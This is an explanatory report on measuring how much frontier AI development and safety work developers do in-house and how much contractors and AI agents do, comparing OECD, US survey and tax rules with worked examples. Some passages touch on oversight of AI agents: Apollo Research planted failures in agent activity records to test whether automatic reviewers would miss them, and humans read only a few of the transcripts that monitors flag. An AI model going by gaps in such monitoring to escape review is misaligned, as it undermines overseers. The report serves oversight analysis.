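# Measuring how much frontier AI development and safety work is done in-house and how much by contractors

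## Who does the work of building and testing frontier AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They employ researchers and engineers, and they also rely on many outside people and firms. Freelancers write and grade training examples, specialist organisations test models for dangerous abilities, and other companies own many of the data centres used for training. The in-house share is the fraction of this work that the developer does itself. Most of the rest goes to contractors, who are people or firms that the developer pays for work but does not employ.

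There is no standard method for measuring how much frontier AI development and safety work is done in-house and how much by contractors. Research statisticians, tax authorities and government contracting officials have long had to determine who did a piece of work, and some of their methods can be applied to frontier AI. Applying them requires knowing something about what the work involves and who usually does it.

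### The stages of the work

Work on a model starts with research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It includes both research that makes models more capable and research on safety and security. Safety and security research is part of safety work, which is any work that aims to find, reduce or guard against harm from a model.

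Employees make most of the decisions at this stage. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use AI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Much of the execution has moved to AI agents, which are programs that use a model and tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of November 2026.

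The agents are much better at some tasks than others. In its November 2026 update *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves a finished model to users. The news site Infobae, in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), reported from the same update that researchers who worked on pretraining credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

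Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous collection of text, images and other data. The data must first be collected and cleaned. Employees design the filters, outside data workers do some of the sorting, and AI agents now generate and filter part of the material. The training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer's employees start and monitor the run, but the chips are often at an external site, meaning a place or computer system where the work runs but that another organisation operates.

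Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic is to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. It is also to pay up to $120.5 billion, over terms that extend into 2029, to SpaceXAI, which trains the rival Grok models. A cloud company's technicians keep the machines running and control who enters the building, but they don't choose what the developer trains.

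Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use, and it takes a great deal of human labour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers buy much of this labour from data vendors, firms that supply human-written examples, ratings or training tasks and usually hire contractors to produce them. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) describes vendors that sell labelled datasets and software for collecting people's scores of model answers, and that work closely with a customer instead of making a single delivery. A doctor who grades a model's medical answers may therefore have a contract with the vendor rather than the developer.

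Whether such people are contractors is in dispute. Combs, in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*, describes a class action that accuses the vendor Surge AI of deliberately misclassifying its annotators as independent contractors. Its competitor Scale AI has reportedly settled lawsuits with similar allegations.

Other suppliers build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or coding tasks where software, rather than a human grader, checks whether the model succeeded. Developers also train on synthetic data generated by a model, and they use AI agents to supply the reward signal that steers training. These methods can shift work from a vendor's freelancers to computers that the developer controls. Under some ways of counting, this raises the in-house share even though employees do no more work.

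Agency staff are hard to classify as in-house or contracted, because a staffing firm pays them but they take daily instructions from the developer's managers and may use its offices and accounts. They can work at almost any stage, for instance running annotation projects, reviewing content or providing technical support. There is little public evidence on how many work for frontier developers.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. It includes red teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to provoke harmful behaviour so that the developer can find the weaknesses first. The developer's employees do much of the evaluation, and AI agents help by preparing test data and summarising findings. Some of the rest is done by external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and by government bodies such as the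 UK's AI Security Institute.

How much an outsider can establish depends on what the developer lets it see. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, assessed in 2026 how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the external evaluator Apollo Research and so have some stake in the argument for outside scrutiny, call this the most extensive independent assessment to date. But redactions cover most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on the computing that Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an external evaluator's employee who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as staff. Outside testing also carries risks, as failures at an outside evaluator showed in 2026.

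Safeguards stop a model from doing harm it is capable of. They include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use certain functions, and monitors that track what agents do. Employees generally design them, but outsiders may supply examples of harmful requests or try to break the safeguards. Apollo Research, for example, planted failures of varying severity in records of real agent activity to see which the automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss.

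After release, the developer continues to monitor the model for misuse and for faults that testing missed. Software does the first review, and people look at a selection. The developer also needs to monitor its own agents, and people do only a tiny part of that work. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them.

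### The formula

The in-house share is a simple fraction:

*in-house share = work done by the developer itself ÷ all work done for the developer*

In-house and contractor work must be measured in the same unit, such as hours or money, and with the same boundary, which is the rule that decides which people, sites and companies count as the developer itself. One possible unit is the full-time equivalent, the hours one full-time worker works in a given period. If a company's employees do 2,000 full-time equivalents of work in a year and its contractors do another 500, the in-house share of human labour is 2,000 ÷ 2,500, or 80%.

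AI agents can outweigh people in that calculation. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. If the made-up company had the same ratio for its employees and counted its agents as in-house workers, it would add 6,200 to both the numerator and the denominator. The in-house share would rise to about 94%, even though the contractors' work hadn't changed.

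An hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in which about 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours. They roughly estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text the agents generated, and they conclude that any ratio of human to AI work will be inflated from now on. This is a good reason to report agent work separately and use the in-house share only for people and firms.

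### Who wants the figure, and why

Managers want to know how much work contractors do partly for security reasons. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of insiders with access to its systems and of people who might seek a job there under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Contractors with access to those systems pose much the same risk, and the developer may know less about how their employer vetted them.

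Dependence on suppliers is a separate worry, which a headcount does not measure. The big cloud companies that rent computing to Anthropic also sell competing models, and according to the prospectus, they could favour their own products in pricing or access to computing capacity. A developer could still be exposed in this way even if it employed all its researchers directly.

Regulators need to know who is responsible for each part of the work. If a vendor's freelancer mishandles dangerous material, or an outside tester lets a model reach systems it should not, the regulator has to find out who gave the instructions and who could have stopped the work. The documents that developers publish with each new model are of limited use for this, because they cover single models at the time of public release and leave out how the company organises its research. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government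 centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to draw up a reporting standard. Their proposal concerns the handover of work from people to AI agents, but the split between employees and contractors would need similar reporting.

Headcounts can also help track oversight of AI research. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. They propose tracking how many researchers each developer has on each team, because a company that needs fewer people to do its research may also have fewer people able to check it. They exclude product, marketing and legal staff but do not say whether to count researchers on contract. If contractors were left out, a developer that moved 200 reviewers from its own payroll to a vendor would report 200 fewer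 people, even though the same people were still reviewing the same output. Counting every contractor, however, would overstate oversight if most of them saw only isolated tasks and had no authority to stop anything.

The parties to any agreement to slow AI development would have the most practical need for this measurement, because work restricted in one place tends to move to another. In August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI could see the shift because both kinds of work appeared in its own records. If the work had gone to a contractor or an affiliated company's data centre, the fall might have looked like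 a real slowdown in those records.

Such an agreement is still hypothetical. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but would slow development only if the whole industry took part. An industry-wide limit would be fairly easy to evade unless it also covered suppliers.

A high in-house share can mean that few outsiders hold sensitive access and that responsibility is easy to trace, but it can also mean that nobody independent has tested the models. A low share might come from extensive outside evaluation or from sending difficult work to badly supervised freelancers. The share therefore has to be broken down by kind of work before anyone can draw a conclusion from it.

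### What developers publish

No frontier developer appears to publish the share of its work done in-house, either overall or for safety work alone. Disclosure about how the work gets done is voluntary and sporadic, and each company chooses its own metrics.

OpenAI comes nearest to measuring the in-house share. Its September 2026 figures compare agents with human labour in the research organisation, but they don't separate employees from contractors. They count every member of that organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In its November update, OpenAI reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, which it attributes to new hires and to existing researchers who changed their focus. Workweeks measure human effort, which is needed to calculate an in-house share, but you can't tell from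 a growth rate how many weeks people worked or what fraction of the total those weeks made up.

Even the agent figures are hard to compare with one another. The September ratio was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the November figure, 5.7, as a ratio to human workdays, but Infobae gives it as 5.7 per researcher per calendar day. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days a week, the November figure is about 8 per human workday.

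## Deciding what counts as in-house

A developer would have to decide which work to count as its own before it could publish its in-house share. Three tests are plausible. Under the employer test, work is in-house if the developer employs the person who does it. Under the direction test, it is in-house if the developer's managers assign the tasks, set the method and can change or stop the work. Under the place test, it is in-house if the developer operates the building or computer system where the work happens.

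The three tests give the same result for many people. A researcher who is on the developer's payroll, takes instructions from its managers and works in its office is in-house on all three. A freelancer who grades answers at home, on a data vendor's platform and under the vendor's instructions, is a contractor on all three. The results conflict for agency staff, visiting researchers, outside testers and rented machines.

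The employer test is usually the easiest to apply, because payroll and tax records show who employs a worker in most cases. A form for the US government's Annual Business Survey, posted on omb.report, has separate boxes for employees, temporary staff, leased employees and contractors. A company can tell employees from independent contractors by the tax form it sends them.

A developer can direct a vendor's work to varying degrees. A developer that sends a vendor a detailed guide to grading answers controls much of the method, even if its managers never speak to the graders. The place test can also be ambiguous, because a cloud company may run the building and the machines while the developer decides who can log in to its part of the system. If the test depends on who operates the machines, a rented data centre is an external site regardless of who controls the accounts.

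### How existing rules draw the line

The most widely used rules for research statistics come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Experts from its member countries met in Frascati, Italy, in 1963 to agree on a standard for surveys. The current edition of that standard is still the *Frascati Manual 2015*. The OECD added complementary guidance in June 2025, and *Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual*, a paper that proposes survey questions, mentions a revision only as a possibility.

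The manual separates intramural research and development (R&D), which a statistical unit such as a company performs itself, from extramural R&D, which it pays others to perform. R&D that the company performs itself is intramural regardless of who funds it. Statisticians exclude extramural spending from the company's total because the firm that did the work also reports it, and adding the two would count it twice.

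The OECD decides who performed the work mainly by who directed it. Its term "external R&D personnel" covers people whom the company does not employ but has "fully integrated" into its projects and manages itself. The company reports their cost as intramural R&D under a separate heading and counts them separately from its employees. The firm that employs them leaves them out of its own R&D figures. A consultant who delivers research to a specific order, without becoming part of the company's projects, does extramural work. The OECD explicitly accepts that a company could therefore perform R&D in-house without employing any R&D staff.

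The OECD tells statisticians to consider how an activity is organised before where it physically takes place, so work on a research ship or at a permanent base in Antarctica can still be intramural. An exception is the cost of people who work remotely from another country for a long time, which usually counts as extramural. The OECD doesn't define how long that is.

The manual's treatment of purchased services could affect frontier developers more than its rules about staff. If a company contracts out tasks that its own R&D needs, the payment generally counts as intramural, or in-house, spending, even if the tasks aren't themselves research. Much of what developers buy from data vendors fits that description. Statisticians who followed the manual could therefore count most of a developer's spending on human ratings as in-house. They would count the raters as the developer's personnel only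 if the contract identified them and the developer managed their work.

In the United States, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) and the Census Bureau have used a similar split. For the 2023 survey of business R&D, NCSES's *Question By Question Guidance* told companies to start with all the R&D they had paid for and subtract contract R&D and payments to partners in joint projects. The remainder was the R&D the company had performed itself. It still included fees for agency staff and on-site consultants, rent for equipment, and purchased computing time.

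The same guidance told companies to leave agency staff and consultants out of their employee count, so the spending and headcount figures used different rules. A hypothetical company with 400 employees and 100 agency workers, all of whom do research and cost $200,000 a year each, would report $100 million of R&D performed in-house but only 400 employees. Dividing the spending by the headcount would give $250,000 per person, which is 25% too high.

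The U.S. Census Bureau discontinued that survey after the 2024 survey year and now collects the data through the Annual Business Survey, according to the bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*. The bureau planned the R&D questions as a permanent module of the merged survey, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) states that the merger required changes to the questions. The 2023 guidance still shows how the split works, although its cost lines may not match those in the 2026 questionnaire.

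National surveys also differ in how much of a company they cover. Ireland's Central Statistics Office asks separately about in-house and subcontracted R&D, but its *Business Expenditure on Research and Development 2025* covers only a group's enterprises in Ireland. The 2023 US survey covered majority-owned subsidiaries worldwide. A developer with a large Dublin office could correctly report a different in-house share in each survey.

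The US research tax credit, in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, uses the employer test for labour. In the April 2026 text, which PolicyRisk's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* reprints, in-house research expenses are supplies, payments for the right to use computers, and the wages of employees who do the research or directly supervise or support it. Contract research expenses are generally 65% of what the company pays anyone other than its employees for qualified research, or 75% for payments to certain non-profit research consortia.

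The 65% rate determines how much of a payment to a contractor can earn the tax credit. Using it to measure how much of the work contractors did would inflate the in-house share. A company that spends $600 million on its own research and $400 million on contractors has an in-house share of 60% by spending. With the tax credit figures, the $400 million would count as only $260 million, and the in-house share would appear to be about 70%.

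Under the official text on GovInfo, a company also can't count computer rent to the extent that it receives payment for the use of substantially identical property. A developer that rented chips and sublet similar ones to another company could therefore count less of its rent as an in-house expense, even though its research hadn't changed.

Section 41 also excludes research outside the United States, Puerto Rico and other US possessions. In an example from the Treasury regulations on eCFR, which appears to apply to earlier tax years, a scientist works partly in an American laboratory and partly at a test station in Antarctica. Generally, only the wages for the American work qualify. Under the OECD's rules, the scientist's whole year could count as in-house. The 2023 survey rules would count work at Google DeepMind's London headquarters as in-house R&D of its American parent, but section 41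 would exclude it.

These rules also differ in the work they cover. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey FAQ*, research can qualify for the tax credit if it is new to the company, whereas the survey covers only work that aims to advance the state of the art. Section 41 excludes routine data collection, routine testing for quality control, and research after commercial production begins, so it would probably exclude much of the data labelling and the monitoring of released models. A developer therefore could not calculate the in-house share of its safety work from its tax return.

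### Six hard cases

The table applies the three tests to six cases that frontier developers are likely to encounter. It assumes a typical arrangement for each, and a different contract could change some answers.

| Case | Does the developer employ the worker? | Does the developer direct the work? | Does the developer operate the place or system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency worker at a desk in the lab | No | Yes | Yes |
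| Research fellow paid through another body | No | Usually | Depends on where the fellow works |
| Embedded evaluator | No | No | Yes |
| Newly acquired subsidiary | Only if the subsidiary counts as part of the developer | Often not at first, unless the subsidiary counts as part of the developer | Only if the subsidiary counts as part of the developer |
| Rented data centre | No, the cloud company employs the technicians | Yes for the training run, no for maintenance | No |
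| AI agent supervised by an employee | Does not apply | Yes | Depends on whose machines it uses |

**Agency worker.** Under the OECD's rules, the agency worker's research would normally be intramural because the developer manages it. In one of the manual's examples, a staffing agency sends a company a clerk to do research-related office work and can replace the clerk without the company's approval. The company includes the agency's fee in its R&D spending but does not count the clerk among its R&D personnel. Under section 41, if the developer is not an agency researcher's employer for tax purposes, the agency's fee would be a contract expense and only 65% of it would count.

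**Research fellow.** A non-profit might pay a fellow's stipend while one of the developer's employees chooses the topic and supervises the research. The OECD counts research grant holders who are not on the payroll as external personnel, although it expects to find them mainly in universities and government laboratories. A measure based on the developer's spending could miss the fellow completely. If the non-profit paid the whole stipend, the fellow could test the developer's models for a year without adding any labour cost to the developer's survey return or its claim for the tax credit.

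Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, but their own employer decides what they examine. Under the OECD's rules, they would not count as the developer's personnel, because the developer does not manage their work. If the developer's managers chose what to examine, the evaluators would lose much of the independence that makes them useful. Anthropic has indicated it would accept embedded evaluators.

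The US survey was less clear about such people. If the developer paid for the evaluation, its accountants might enter the fee as contract R&D, which the survey counted as work by others, or under on-site consultants, which it counted as work by the company itself. In the second case, an independent evaluation could raise the developer's in-house share.

**Newly acquired subsidiary.** Before it can apply any test, the developer has to decide which companies make up "the developer". A subsidiary may remain the legal employer of its staff and keep its own managers, offices and computers for months after the purchase, so its work can fail all three tests if the developer counts only the parent company. If the developer counts the whole group, the same work passes all three on the day of the purchase, which can make yearly figures from before and after the purchase hard to compare.

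In the 2023 US survey, a developer that owned more than 50% of a data vendor would have counted the vendor's research as its own, and otherwise would have treated the vendor as a third party. An American company included its foreign subsidiaries but treated a foreign parent like any other supplier. Section 41 treats all members of a controlled group of companies as one taxpayer. Under the OECD's rules, what counts as in-house depends on the statistical unit. If that unit is a single company, research by another company in the same group is extramural.

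Under all three sets of rules, renting a data centre does not by itself make the research extramural. The OECD treats the rent as a cost of intramural R&D, NCSES left purchased computing time in the company's own total, and section 41 counts computer rent as an in-house expense. This is reasonable if a data centre is a piece of equipment, since a biologist who rents a microscope still does the experiment.

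But frontier developers spend so much on computing that it can dominate the calculation. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on its own staff, $1 billion on contract research and $10 billion on rented computing. Under the usual rules, its in-house share would be $12 billion out of $13 billion, or 92%. Without the computing, it would be 67%. Neither percentage shows that the developer rents all its computing, which someone worried about dependence on suppliers would need to know.

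Buying the chips instead of renting them would change the figures again. The OECD counts the full price in the year of purchase, while NCSES counted depreciation over the years of use. Section 41 excludes depreciable equipment from supplies, so a developer's in-house expenses for the tax credit could fall if it replaced rented chips with its own, even though it would be operating more of the system itself. The text of section 41 also does not specify whether a training run takes place in the United States if researchers in California start it on machines in Norway.

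An AI agent has no employer, but its work is under the developer's direction if one of the developer's employees assigns the task and can stop it. That authority may mean little, though, when people read so few of the agents' transcripts. If a contractor assigns and supervises the task, the work counts as the contractor's, even if the agent uses the developer's own model.

The OECD's definition of R&D personnel covers only people, and excludes even volunteers who lend computer processing to a research project. Under existing rules, a survey would therefore record the supervising employee's time and some of the cost of computing, but no labour by an AI agent.

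### Recording three answers for each piece of work

If a developer had to choose one test, the best would probably be who directs the work. This test identifies who could have changed or stopped the work, and it is the closest to international statistical practice. It would be much less useful to someone investigating a leak, who needs to know which outsiders had access to the developer's systems. Someone checking whether annotators are really independent contractors needs to know both who pays them and who directs them.

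For each piece of work, developers should therefore record the names of the employer, the organisation that directed the work and the operator of the place or system. Names are better than a yes or no because the boundary of what counts as in-house can change. If a developer later buys a vendor, an analyst can recalculate the share with the vendor counted as in-house or as a contractor.

The following made-up safety project involves 100 full-time equivalents of human labour.

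| Group | Full-time equivalents | Developer employs | Developer directs | Developer operates the place |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Employees in the developer's office | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency workers in the developer's office | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research fellows at a non-profit's office | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Embedded evaluators | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Freelancers on a vendor's platform | 15 | No | No | No |

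The in-house share is 50% when work is classified by who employs the worker, 80% by who directs the work and 75% by where it is done. The difference between 50% and 80% comes from 30 full-time equivalents of work by people the developer manages but does not employ. An analyst needs the full record to see that 70 full-time equivalents of work were both directed by the developer and done on its premises, because the three percentages don't show how the groups overlap.

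The main objection is that this takes more work than putting one label on each contract. Payroll systems already record the employer, but someone would have to find out who directed the work, which might change partway through a project. A vendor might also refuse to name its subcontractors. The developer could reduce the work by keeping one entry for each project or contract and adding another only when there was a change in the employer, the location or who directed the work.

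U.S. law already requires some of this work, because companies that the Census Bureau selects for its Annual Business Survey must answer it. The bureau accepts their best estimates when they don't have exact figures. A developer could also use estimates if it labeled them as such. Recording who directed each project would take additional effort, though, because the survey collects totals.

Publishing the results is more difficult, because three percentages are harder to explain than one and a company could advertise whichever looked best. A detailed breakdown might also reveal a small supplier's business or help an attacker identify outsiders with access to sensitive systems. The Census Bureau avoids this problem by keeping companies' answers confidential, but this means the public cannot use its statistics to find any one developer's in-house share.

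A developer could publish the three percentages together and give the full breakdown to an auditor or regulator under a duty of confidentiality. In the made-up project, the public would see 50%, 80% and 75%, and the auditor would also see that agency workers supplied 20 full-time equivalents and embedded evaluators supplied five.

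## Choosing a unit: people, hours, money, computing or output

Even after a developer sets a boundary, its in-house share depends on the unit it uses. A freelancer who grades answers for ten hours a week counts as one person, a quarter of a full-time worker, and a tiny part of the developer's spending.

Results can differ widely depending on the unit, as the example of a hypothetical developer shows. It has 2,000 research employees, who each work 1,800 hours and cost $600,000 a year. Data vendors supply it with 9,000 contractors, who each work 400 hours a year, at $100 an hour. It also pays for 150 external evaluators, who each work 1,800 hours a year, at $200 an hour, and rents $5 billion of computing.

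The employees therefore work 3.6 million hours and cost $1.2 billion. The vendors' contractors also work 3.6 million hours but cost only $360 million. The evaluators add 270,000 hours and $54 million. If only employees count as in-house labour, the developer can calculate five different shares:

| Unit | Calculation | In-house share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| People | 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 9,000 + 150) | 17.9% | How many of the people who did the work were employees? |
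| Hours | 3.6 million ÷ (3.6 million + 3.6 million + 0.27 million) | 48.2% | How much of the human working time came from employees? |
| Labour cost | $1,200 million ÷ ($1,200 million + $360 million + $54 million) | 74.3% | How much of the spending on labour went to employees? |
| All spending, with rented computing as external | $1,200 million ÷ ($1,614 million + $5,000 million) | 18.1% | How much of the budget did not go to outside suppliers? |
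| All spending, with rented computing as in-house | ($1,200 million + $5,000 million) ÷ ($1,614 million + $5,000 million) | 93.7% | How much of the budget paid for employees and the computing they used? |

All five calculations are correct. The first and fourth results are almost the same, but only by coincidence, since one is about people and the other is mostly about the price of computing.

### People and hours

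A headcount is most useful for security. If all 9,150 outsiders can see confidential material, the developer has to vet every one of them, including those who work only a few weeks. But a headcount counts someone who worked ten hours the same as someone who worked all year.

The result also depends on when the developer counts. Suppose the 9,000 contractors work full-time for short periods spread evenly over the year. Only about 2,000 of them would be working on a typical day, so a one-day count would give an in-house share of 48.2%. If they all worked a few hours every week instead, a one-day count would give 17.9%. A developer that publishes a headcount should therefore state whether it covers one day or everyone who worked during the year.

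Counting hours avoids this problem. If 1,800 hours count as one full-time equivalent, the invented developer has 2,000 full-time equivalents from employees, 2,000 from the vendors' contractors and 150 from evaluators, so the share is again 48.2%. Hours are the best single unit for comparing human effort, although they give the same weight to deciding whether to train a model as to grading answers for the same length of time.

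Hours can be hard to establish. Many salaried researchers don't fill in timesheets, so a developer might have to assume a standard number of hours per year. If the invented developer's employees actually worked 2,400 hours each, the in-house share would be 55.4%. Vendors that pay by the task might know how many answers a contractor graded but not how long the grading took.

### Money and computing

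Money is easier to trace because the developer already keeps accounts. Its main drawback is that it weights work by price. An employee's hour costs the invented developer about $333, compared with $100 for a vendor contractor's. If the vendors doubled their rate, the in-house share of labour cost would fall from 74.3% to 60.8%, even though everyone did the same work.

A developer's spending also excludes work that someone else pays for, such as that of the research fellow on a non-profit's stipend. If a charity funded the 150 evaluators, the in-house share of the developer's labour cost would rise to 76.9%, but the in-house share of hours would stay at 48.2%.

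Computing dominates any share of total spending. Here, changing only whether rented computing counts as in-house moves the result from 18.1% to 93.7%. If the same machines cost half as much to rent, the two figures would be 29.2% and 89.9%.

Developers should report computing separately from labour, preferably in a physical unit such as chip-hours or the number of calculations. Even then, computing is a poor guide to how much attention a subject receives. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time but need less computing than frontier training.

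### Output

A developer could also count outputs, such as lines of code, completed experiments, graded answers or evaluation reports. This would show who produced each kind of output, but there is no obvious way to add the different kinds together. The invented developer's in-house share might be close to 100% for code but close to zero for graded answers, since its vendors' contractors mostly write and grade examples.

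Revenue per employee avoids adding unlike things, but it leaves out contractors, so a company can raise it just by moving work to them. Mint reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the latest 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before. The invented developer would match the higher figure if it had revenue of $13.2 billion and no employees outside research. Dividing the same revenue by all 4,150 full-time equivalents gives about $3.2 million.

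### Metrics that developers could adopt

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Four of them use the units above: researcher time, headcount by team, the distribution of computing, and the capital share of spending. The paper does not say how to count contractors in any of the four. It mentions contracting only as a way for companies to have outside organisations collect the data.

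A company could measure researcher time with software that records how researchers divide it between activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI-generated work. An AI system could classify the activities from what is on each researcher's screen. The company would then report the mean and median percentage of time researchers spend on each activity.

Chan and colleagues warn that time is an imperfect guide to the quality or quantity of work. The tracking software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and it can't measure mental effort. Comparing people who have different skills or work on different problems is also hard, and a change in company priorities could shift the results without any change in automation. Employees may object to the tracking for privacy reasons.

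Contractors would complicate the averages. Suppose the invented developer's employees spend 20% of their time reviewing AI-generated work and its vendors' contractors spend 80%. Excluding the evaluators, the mean would be 69% across people, because contractors far outnumber employees, and 50% when weighted by hours. If the developer installed the software only on its employees' computers, it would report 20%.

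Besides the headcount of each team, Chan and colleagues want to know how senior the researchers are and how their performance varies, which a company might estimate from salaries or computing budgets. They consider headcount fairly easy to compile because human resources departments already have the records. But those records might omit people paid by a vendor, so the easiest version of this metric would probably cover only employees.

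Headcount could fall because AI is replacing researchers, or because of a funding cycle, the labour market or a change of strategy. It could also stay stable while AI automates some of the work. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might keep hiring for the tasks that AI can't yet do.

The distribution of computing is the share of a developer's calculations used for each of pretraining, later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and use by customers. A shift towards internal use could mean that AI agents are doing more of the research. But the shares can change because more efficient methods reduce the computing an activity needs, or because customer demand rises or falls. Companies may also define the categories differently.

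Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels each job submitted to a computing cluster. This would work for rented machines if the developer controlled the jobs. It would not cover computing that a vendor used on its own account to build training environments, or that an evaluator used to test a copy of the model elsewhere.

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing:

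*capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100*

Total spending includes labour, computing and other costs. If all of the invented developer's computing is for research, its capital share is $5,000 million ÷ $6,614 million, or 75.6%. The share is the same whether the accountants put the vendors' fees under labour or other costs. Leaving out the vendors and evaluators would raise it to 80.6% and make the company look more automated than it was.

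A rising capital share can also come from larger training runs, more expensive chips or wasteful use of computing. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure, proposed by Philip Trammell, of how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. It would have to include the vendors' freelancers and the technicians who maintain rented machines, and would be much harder to calculate from one company's accounts.

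Companies would collect most of these data themselves, so the results would be difficult to verify. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that it is also unclear what value of any such metric would indicate too much risk. Such a threshold matters for deciding when to stop development, but a measure of who does the work can be useful without one.

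### When AI agents do the work

When an AI agent takes over a task, the human hours disappear from the labour figures. The effect on the in-house share depends on whose work the agent replaces.

If agents replaced half of the invented developer's vendor contractors, its in-house share of hours would rise from 48.2% to 63.5%. If agents replaced half of its employees instead, the share would fall to 31.7%. In both cases people would work 1.8 million fewer hours, and neither percentage would show how much work the agents did.

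An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much the agents' share of the work depends on the unit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The company scored results on a scale where 0% was what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and 100% was what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

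If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents accounted for 91% of the combined hours. If each researcher cost as much per hour as an employee of the invented developer, the agents accounted for about 40% of the combined cost. The scores can't be turned into shares of the work, because the two groups attempted the same problem. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

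#### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's most prominent figures are about code. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Mint, citing the prospectus, reports that the share had reached 90% of contributions by September 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

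The May figure is a share of lines merged to production. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower May figure conservative because its method of attributing code to Claude has gaps, and because some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude are automatically generated rather than written by hand.

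These percentages are shares of output and do not show how much labour people still do. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. According to the prospectus, the increase was 45 times for the average engineer in the third quarter. At the 90% share for September, the remainder would be about 4.5 times the 2024 output.

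The calculation shows that Claude's share could reach 90% even if nobody wrote less code than before. It doesn't mean that engineers now type 4.5 times as much code, because some of the remainder is automatically generated, and one Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

The count of lines also leaves out the time engineers spend directing Claude and reviewing what it writes. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent the whole day reviewing Claude's code could do a full day of in-house labour without writing a single line.

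Lines of code are also a weak measure of productivity. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expected the true effect to be somewhat smaller.

Some of the extra output also does not replace any human labour. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic cites it as work that would not otherwise have happened. Adding four years of labour to the in-house total would therefore count work that no person did or would have done.

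#### Research led by Claude

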